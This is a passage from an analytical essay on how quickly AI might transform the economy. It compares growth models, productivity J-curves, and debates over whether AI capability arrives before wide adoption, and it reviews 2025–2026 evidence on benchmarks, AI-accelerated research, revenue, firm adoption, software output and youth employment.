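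GATE's forecasts depend heavily on its investment assumption. The model sets spending at the level an ideal planner would choose to give households the best lifetime outcome, which for AI investment in 2025 came to about $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output. Real companies have to persuade lenders and shareholders, and nobody was going to spend that much. GATE includes bottlenecks, but it uses a single fixed number for how well human and AI labour combine, and it leaves out rules that might keep lawyers' or judges' work for humans. Erdil himself doubted the 30% forecast, partly because he doubted the model. If AI investment kept falling far short of GATE's path, the model's dates would be wrong even if its account of automation was right.

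### Jones and the slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti also allow AI to automate research, and their model has a similar loop. Automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research produces better machines that can take over more tasks. They base the speed of the loop on American history since 1950. They attribute most past productivity growth to moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. They estimate that without any new automation after 1950, TFP growth in American businesses up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

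They run the model at two speeds. In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in American business as a whole, and growth creeps up from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the advantage is 9.5 points. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income is a sign that the model has left something out, such as a shortage of land or energy.)

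If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. But in the slower version of their model, this limit makes no visible difference for the first 75 years, so we would learn almost nothing from ordinary growth figures for the rest of the century about whether AI could eventually do everything.

The slower version is less certain than its smooth curves make it look. Jones and Tonetti had no historical record of which tasks machines had taken over, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The slower version is also close to the threshold for explosive growth, which occurs when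 Jones and Tonetti's measure of the feedback's strength is above 1. That measure is 0.95 in the slower version and 2.06 in the faster one. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year if bottlenecks kept shrinking towards zero, but the economy would take a very long time to get there.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds strong reasons in Jones's work to expect modest growth effects in the medium term. This assumes that AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If all machines start to improve as computers have, growth would be close to 10% within fifteen years.

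Some critics think even the faster version is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because AI will automate work sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. That disagreement is largely about when AI will be able to do the work. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) raises objections that would apply even if everyone agreed on the timing. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks together in a fixed pattern, but real firms would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't treat ideas about AI separately, so AI can't speed up its own development more than it speeds up other progress. And it leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment in AI while the human workforce grew slowly.

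The objection about bottlenecks seems the strongest, because the theory supports it. When tasks are complements, the ones that AI can't do take a growing share of spending, so the reward for automating them keeps rising. But a large reward doesn't guarantee that anyone will manage to automate them, and some bottlenecks exist because the law requires a person or customers insist on one. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building a model with them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model that may include them. In it, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough.

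Evidence from research could show whether the loop is speeding up. AI Frontiers suggests checking whether scientific output starts to rise with spending on computing rather than with the number of researchers, whether each dollar of research yields more patents, and whether projects reach their first patent sooner. In May 2026 it reported no clear change in American patents per researcher. Patents are slow and not a very good measure of discovery, so research could accelerate for some years before patent data showed it.

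### Why measured productivity can fall first

All these models describe output once AI is doing the work. But firms first have to reorganise, as factories did for electric motors, and the statistics mostly don't count reorganisation as output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises it as follows: general-purpose technologies can require large investments in organisation that go unmeasured at first, and measured gains appear only later.

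Suppose an accounting firm's 100 employees complete 100 audits a year. The firm then takes ten of them off audits for a year to redesign its procedures around AI. It completes 90 audits that year, so its measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten employees have also developed valuable new procedures. The next year, all 100 employees work on audits and complete 120. Measured productivity rises by a third in that year, but it is only 20% above its original level. The statistics therefore understate AI's benefits at first and then overstate how fast productivity is improving.

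People on both sides can use the J-curve. Someone who expects rapid change can explain weak productivity figures as the dip before the rise. Acemoglu uses it to argue that his estimate may be too high, and cites research in which the flat part lasts at least 20 years for digital technologies. On that schedule, most of the gains from tools adopted in 2024 would come after the ten years his estimate covers.

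People can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing productivity figure, since a useless technology would also produce a dip. The two cases should look different inside firms. If there is a J-curve, companies with poor productivity figures should be spending heavily on retraining and new procedures, and those that started first should recover first. If early adopters are still no more productive than similar firms several years after they finished reorganising, AI probably hasn't helped them much.

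## Whether AI can reach human-level ability before it is widely used

In a J-curve, the technology works from the start and firms take years to learn how to use it. AI may not develop in that order. If developers can build human-level AI only by deploying weaker versions across the economy and learning from the results, firms will have done much of their reorganising by the time it arrives, and the lag before it changes the economy could be close to zero. If developers can build it in a laboratory, firms will still have most of their reorganising to do.

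### Learning from real use

Narayanan and Kapoor think developers will need the outside world to reach strong AGI. In the joint essay in Asterisk, they call strong AGI "a joint property of the system and its environment", and they don't expect anyone to reach it just by training larger language models.

One argument in *AI as Normal Technology* is that biology does not set the limits of human ability. People can forecast elections today because they have polls, training and computers, not because they have better brains than their distant ancestors. AI is another such tool, so people may become more capable as AI improves, raising the human standard that AI has to meet.

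An AI system's ability also depends on where it is used. An AI accountant might do the whole job at a firm that keeps every invoice in one database but fail at a firm that keeps half its receipts in a drawer. The developer discovers this problem only when the second firm tries the product. The same slow learning from use held back self-driving cars.

This argument makes one claim about what ability is and another about how developers create it, and one can accept the first without the second. Human accountants also do worse in badly run offices, but they take most of their skill with them when they change jobs. If an AI system did well in its first week at firms unlike any it had trained on, the claim that its ability came from the environment would be hard to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor would have a strong case if the system instead needed months of correction at every new firm.

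Even then, developers might not need widespread use. They could learn from fifty accounting firms and then sell to fifty thousand, so most adoption would still come after the AI was capable. One reader of the joint essay asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they thought it extremely unlikely that AI would learn to make complex travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. The fewer examples AI needs, the less its progress depends on how many people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for work in which mistakes take years to show. An architect may not discover for ten winters that a roof leaks, and an AI that learns faster would still have to wait that long to find out.

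### Learning in the laboratory

*AI 2027* argues that developers can get most of the way to human-level ability on their own. AI researchers write code, run experiments on their company's computers and study the results, without needing a hospital or regulator to take part. Computers can check much of this work automatically, which makes it easier for AI to learn. As AI takes over more of the research, the research speeds up, and the company finds algorithms that learn more from less experience. A system built on those algorithms could then learn accountancy during a short spell at a few firms, much as a graduate does.

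Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't overcome external bottlenecks, and they include bottlenecks to both building and deploying AI. Cautious hospitals and courts slow deployment, which lengthens the lag but doesn't stop a company from having strong AGI in its data centre. Only an obstacle to building AGI, such as missing data, would contradict the *AI 2027* team about whether strong AGI or wide use comes first. Narayanan and Kapoor describe some obstacles of this kind in their guide. They think researchers are nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, they have found more unsolved problems than they expected, and they suspect that the AI community may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms.

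In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both researchers there, describe another obstacle. Automated researchers would still need computing power for their experiments, and clever thinking can only partly replace experiments. Erdil and Barnett note that the computing power used for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that software progress depends on experiments.

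They also cite an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the elasticity between thinking and experiments were the same, and each counted for half of research, unlimited thinking would speed up research by a factor of 2^(0.7/0.3), or about five.

A limit of five would rule out the fiftyfold speed-up in *AI 2027*. But it could still let a company do ten years of research in two, which might be enough to reach strong AGI well before most firms had adopted anything like it. Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so the true limit could be much higher or lower. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, calls his own arguments on this point "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, sometime in the next decade, algorithms will improve ten times as fast as now for at least a few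 months while the stock of computing power no more than doubles.

### Automating ordinary jobs first

Erdil and Barnett expect explosive growth eventually, but they think AI will take over a large share of ordinary work before it can fully replace researchers. In a March 2025 podcast, they criticised the idea of a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Barnett expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary tasks such as extracting resources, organising labour and doing routine maintenance.

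One of their reasons is economic. They estimate in the Epoch AI essay that research and development has produced only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so ordinary work is a much larger market for AI companies.

They also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that only 6 of the 14 tasks in an official list for medical scientists need only abstract reasoning, and that just one of those 6 is among the five most important. The other eight include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. AI that could do all 14 tasks could do most other jobs too.

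The example fits medicine better than AI research, which involves no tissue samples. For AI research, Erdil relies on the more general point that real research is messier than writing code and interpreting results. The economic argument is also incomplete. Erdil and Barnett point out that companies usually capture only part of the benefit of their research. But an AI company that builds a better model can use it to improve the next one, so it might automate its own research first even if it could earn more in the short run by automating accountants.

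The three accounts make different predictions about the years before AI can do most cognitive work.

| Who | What produces the ability | What to expect on the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Feedback from real use | AI improves in a field as people there use it, and slowly where feedback is slow |
| The *AI 2027* team | Automated AI research | Progress inside AI companies speeds up sharply while most jobs outside stay the same |
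| Erdil and Barnett | More computing power, increasingly from an economy that AI has partly automated | Several disruptive waves of job automation come before AI can do all of a researcher's work |

Erdil and Barnett agree about how AI will transform the economy, but their dates are far apart. Each year in the table is 2025 plus the number of years Erdil or Barnett gave.

| Event | Forecaster and date of forecast | Median |
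| --- | --- | --- |
| GDP growth above 5% a year for a couple of years | Barnett, March 2025 | 2035–2040 |
| The same | Erdil, March 2025 | About 2060 |
| AI that could do any job that people can do remotely | Erdil, March 2025 | About 2055 |
| Full automation of remote work | Erdil, 26 April 2025 | About 2045 |

Erdil's two answers from March are only about five years apart. His published dates suggested a longer lag of ten to fifteen years, but that is mostly because he changed his date for remote work by ten years without explaining why. Barnett separated capability from growth more explicitly. He was only 70–80% sure that growth would exceed 30% a year even if AI could do everything humans do with a modest amount of computing power.

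Erdil's dates are late mainly because he thinks AI is improving slowly at the skills that most jobs need. His example is chess, where computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold improvement in hardware and software to go from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion. Humans vary so much at chess because evolution never selected for it, and they vary little at running or handling objects, which it did select for. Skills that nearly everyone has, such as changing a plan when something goes wrong, should therefore be harder for AI to match, although people hardly notice them.

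His example in March 2025 was a Claude model that needed about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, despite having read countless guides to it. AI agents have improved a great deal since then. But 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* still counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. (Erdil has since co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, as Patel noted when interviewing him. That gives him a commercial interest in broad automation, though not an obvious one in late dates.)

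### Customers pay for computing power

Using AI also helps fund more capable AI. Customers pay for AI that does part of a job, and AI companies spend the revenue on chips that help them build a more capable system. GATE has a similar loop between output and investment. If computing power is the main constraint, AI has to spread to some extent before it can reach human-level ability, even if developers learn nothing from their customers.

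Erdil's date of 2045 depends partly on this link. He assumed AI would be able to do all remote work when its revenue matched the wages people earn for that work, which he put at about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the chip company Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and assumed the growth rate would fall by about 30% each time revenue doubled.

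A modest slowdown of this kind compounds with each doubling. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes 1.4 years and the seventh takes 8.5. Six doublings then take about 17 years in total and seven take 26, which fits Erdil's median of 20 years.

The $20 trillion threshold is questionable because AI could do all this work for much less than people are paid. At a tenth of human wages, the threshold would fall to $2 trillion in revenue, which takes three or four fewer doublings to reach. Since the last doublings are the slowest, this would bring the date forward by more than a decade.

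Erdil answers that the first AI systems able to do demanding remote jobs won't be cheap. He expects them to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people they replace. By his estimate of the brain's computing power, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips in late 2024 together matched only about four million brains. A company could therefore have a system capable of any remote job and still be unable to run enough copies to change the economy.

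Revenue is also the main reason Erdil has brought his dates forward. In 2023 he thought the leading AI companies might be earning $30–100 billion a year in ten years' time. By March 2025 he expected them to reach that level in 2028 or 2029, and he considered revenue more informative than AI's progress in mathematics. By then he had also shortened his estimate of the time until AI could do any remote job from 40 years to 30.

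But a company doesn't need to sell to the whole economy. Programmers alone might provide a lot of revenue, and investors can fund it before customers do. OpenAI didn't expect to be cash-flow positive until 2029, according to Erdil, so it needed outside funding in the meantime.

But investors could lose patience if most firms were still only experimenting with AI. Slow diffusion would then delay capability as well as lengthen the lag. In the earlier example, the capability date and the lag each had a standard deviation of 8 years. A correlation of +0.5 between them would raise the standard deviation of the impact date from 11 years to about 14.

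### AI research in 2026

Anthropic has published the most data on whether AI is speeding up AI research. In September 2026 it reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI leads a task when it can do most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work, meaning it did large chunks under close direction. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

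A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including messages between staff. Claude investigated how people did the tasks, and a separate Claude model then rated how far AI had automated them, so Anthropic's AI was grading its own contribution. The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have been 35% faster.

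In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A later study by METR suggests it has now roughly reached that point. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff and unreleased results. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up.

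METR's estimate is the best evidence so far for the *AI 2027* team's mechanism, but the public can check little of it. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered the strongest support for its conclusions. METR's measure also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that the pace of progress on easily checked tasks had doubled and still doubt that the models were getting better at messy jobs. A doubling is also well short of the tenfold acceleration that Erdil thought unlikely.

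Some Anthropic employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that a staff survey had too small a sample and that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. It also criticised the company for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. Even accurate answers about individual speed could overstate the company's progress, because faster employees still have to wait for experiments and for each other.

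AI companies also have to reorganise around AI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Human review then became the bottleneck, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal study, published in October, which found that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for people. The share of interactive AI sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A Russian report on the study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced could take over half the working week. Anthropic should adapt faster than a hospital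 because it has more expertise and fewer outside rules, but the diffusion view seems to apply to it too.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

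In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended work, giving them the research questions behind two unpublished AI studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that AI was still much better at carrying out research than at judging it. In September, Cunningham and colleagues also found that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining.

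Some forecasters nevertheless expect AI to close this gap soon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. The new evidence came mostly from large programming tasks with easily checked results, so the forecast depends on how far that skill carries over to choosing and interpreting experiments.

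### When a system counts as able

Whether capability comes before use also depends on how strictly one defines capability. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* requires AI to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. In an essay for Epoch AI, a researcher forecast when AI would do parts of their own job, and counted a task as completed only if the result was good enough to use in practice. Karger and colleagues' survey likewise required AI to be as cheap and reliable as people. These definitions exclude systems that only do well in tests, but they also count some of the work of diffusion as capability.

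Reliability is the clearest case, because people can often establish it only by using a system. If an AI accountant completes n independent audits without a serious mistake, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 audits would therefore take about 30,000 audits in a row without a serious mistake. Some of these could be simulated, but only if the simulations contained the same odd cases as real audits. The firms that provided the real audits would already have begun to adopt the system.

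The AI Futures Project counts an AI as an automated coder if an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. This test also depends on adoption, because a company that had rebuilt its work around AI would lose more by giving it up than a company that had just started using it. The same model could therefore pass the test at the first company and fail it at the second. By this definition, capability depends partly on the environment, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim.

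Suppose a system can do most cognitive work in 2030, becomes as cheap and reliable as people in 2036, and transforms the economy in 2045. A forecaster who dates capability from 2030 will report a lag of 15 years, and one who dates it from 2036 will report a lag of 9, even though they expect the same events.

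## How capability and use have moved since 2025

AI capability and use have both grown since the two camps set out their views in 2025, but some measures have changed much faster than others. Test scores have risen fastest, and OpenAI's revenue has roughly tripled. The share of American firms using AI has risen slowly, and the share of companies reporting any effect on profit hasn't changed.

### Test scores

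Both camps in the joint essay thought AI might top benchmarks including ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a collection of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans could solve every game and that the best AI model scored 0.5%. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30% for that model. In September, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new model, in a test that cost $26,000.

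These scores depend partly on the harness, the software that presents each puzzle to the model and controls what it can remember. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that OpenAI's rivals can't use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown a large effect from letting an older model keep its earlier reasoning and compress old material. Some of the rise since March may therefore reflect better testing software. ARC Prize doesn't treat either of Astra's scores as proof of AGI, because the games are closed and predictable in ways that the real world isn't.

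SWE-bench scores, also on the joint essay's list, have become hard to interpret. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

High scores on these tests don't favour either camp, since both thought them possible.

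### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon is meant to be easier to relate to work. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

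In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities needed for AI research are still rising quickly but are getting harder to measure. Models did worse when a task required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. METR had models design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

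The time-horizon scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If he is right, a doubling of the horizon now represents more progress than it did when the best models had horizons between 2 and 30 minutes.

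The doubling time of the trend is also better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could really be 7 or 37 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest human testers.

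A bigger worry is that success on tasks with clear answers may be a poor guide to performance in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with data OpenAI and Google have released on their internal AI use, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the trend implies. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than the trend from June to October 2026. Employees choose what to give the AI and may give it harder work as it improves, so this isn't a controlled test. Still, it is some of the best evidence that the time horizon overstates what AI can do in a real job.

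In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi has the opposite worry, that public tests understate progress because companies keep their best models to themselves. He reads METR's study of Anthropic as showing that the pace of progress has nearly doubled when internal models are included, though the public models alone could support the view that it had barely changed. This would affect estimates of when AI can do most cognitive work, but other firms can't reorganise around the internal models until they can buy them.

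### How many people use AI, and how much

The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to US Census Bureau surveys that asked the same question both times, cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). That is a rise of half a percentage point a month, and at that rate half of all firms would be using AI in early 2031. This measure gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size.

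Individual workers have adopted AI more quickly. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a poll in which 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. It also notes that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. Personal computers took 20 years to reach most American homes after the first mass-market model appeared in 1981. The comparison favors AI because people use it on computers and internet connections they already have.

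Large companies are ahead of the average firm. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. That figure could hide some progress, because it doesn't rise when a company that already reported an effect earns more from AI. But if agents were raising profits at many companies, some that had reported no effect should have started to report one.

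AI developers' revenue has grown much faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). It was nearing $70 billion in September 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion, according to one source cited in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). These figures were unaudited. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so it will have to publish audited accounts, but annualised revenue isn't a standard accounting measure and may remain hard to check.

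| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best ARC-AGI-3 score (Standard harness for the latest) | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| METR's time horizon | About 3.6 hours (GPT-5, August 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Over $20 billion (2025) | Nearly $70 billion (September 2026) |
| Large companies scaling up agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (August 2026) |
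| American firms using AI | 18% (November 2025) | 22% (July 2026) |
| Companies reporting any effect on profit | 37% (2025) | 37% (August 2026) |

Revenue can grow much faster than the number of users if existing users spend more. At one software company, monthly spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. In the Census figures, a company like this would count as one adopter throughout.

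### From code to software that people use

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is about that company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He would judge this by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

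AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers' output in the same month to account for other changes at the company. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, although other methods gave smaller and less certain effects. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by about 12% at first, and most of the gain came later, as developers used it more. The gain was also much larger in newer parts of the codebase than in older ones, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

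The number of pull requests at the company tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that the company had to undo didn't rise, but that measure would miss faults that take longer to appear. The researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. They didn't measure whether the extra code was worth anything to customers.

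Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the later year might have been using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

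| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage because people still have to review the changes, combine them and decide when a product is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. They based this on autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. In their model, if output at one stage is multiplied by g, output at the next is multiplied by g′, where

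1/g′³ = 0.75/g³ + 0.25

The power of three comes from the elasticity, and 0.75 is the weight of the earlier stage. Starting with unlimited code and applying the formula to each of the five steps from lines of code to releases gives an increase in releases of only about 9%. The model is very simplified, but it shows how little is left to gain from writing code faster. The measured increase with all three kinds of tool was larger, at 30%, presumably because agents also do some of the later work, such as preparing whole pull requests. The gap between code and releases could therefore keep narrowing as AI takes on more stages.

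Even released software may go unused. About 100,000 new iPhone apps appeared in April 2026, compared with 30,000–50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025. But the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed about the same, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions didn't rise either. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. These figures also exclude software that many companies write for their own use.

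### Productivity and jobs

The same shrinkage appears in other kinds of work. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. Gains were generally smaller still in workplaces where researchers hadn't arranged the experiment. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so the results may exaggerate what AI adds to a whole job. Any effect is harder to see in the national growth and unemployment figures that Thompson cited.

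Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22–25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Older workers were much less affected. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, put the young workers' employment 19% below that of their peers. One would expect this pattern if AI did the routine work that firms used to give to beginners.

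However, Karger and colleagues describe findings that make AI a less certain explanation. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing beginners, the firms using it should have cut the most beginner jobs. Another study found that the mix of occupations in the United States had stayed broadly stable. A third found that employment had lagged in the industries most exposed to AI, but wages there hadn't fallen.

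The Danish result is the strongest of these objections because it tests the link between AI and jobs within firms. It isn't conclusive, since the study came out in 2025, before the most capable agents were released, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones. If executives cut jobs in anticipation of AI, that would also weaken the link between adoption and job losses. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody has shown that it explains most of the 19% gap.

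### What would change each side's mind

Supporters of the diffusion view can point to the flat profit figure and to how little of the extra code ends up in released products. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. People who expect short timelines think today's bottlenecks are temporary. In Zvi's reading, METR's November study found no clear bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further, and simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The AI Futures Project can accept the flat profit figure too, since it expected slow adoption at this stage.

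Flat results would count against the short-timeline view if AI also got much better at messy work. Suppose models learn to design useful evaluations for METR and finish week-long projects inside AI companies, and firms can buy them. If software releases are still up by only 30% two years later, and profits at most companies are still unaffected, better AI would not be shortening the lag as that view predicts. If Naam's data are right and AI remains bad at messy work, the short-timeline camp would instead be wrong about when the capability arrives.

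Adoption that sped up as the systems improved would count against the diffusion view. Revenue alone can't show this, because a few heavy users could account for most of the growth. Stronger evidence would be if firms that had held back began to adopt and the Census figure started to rise by two or three points a month. Larger gains in old, awkward codebases would also count against the view, since existing arrangements get in the way most there.

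The learning curve offers a more direct test. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers took about nine months to double their output. If people who first pick up AI in 2027 double theirs within a month, the delay must have depended mostly on the tools. If they still need nine months with much better models, it probably comes from the people and the way they work. The existing data can't separate these explanations, because better models arrived while developers were gaining experience. As a check, the researchers estimated the effect of a model release in August 2025, when there was none, and found an effect as large as those of the real releases.

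Appel and colleagues had the same difficulty with Claude's users. The share of conversations in which people handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months, either because Claude had improved or because people had learned to trust it with more. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare firms that started using the same model at different times.

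## Risks that can come before AI spreads through the economy

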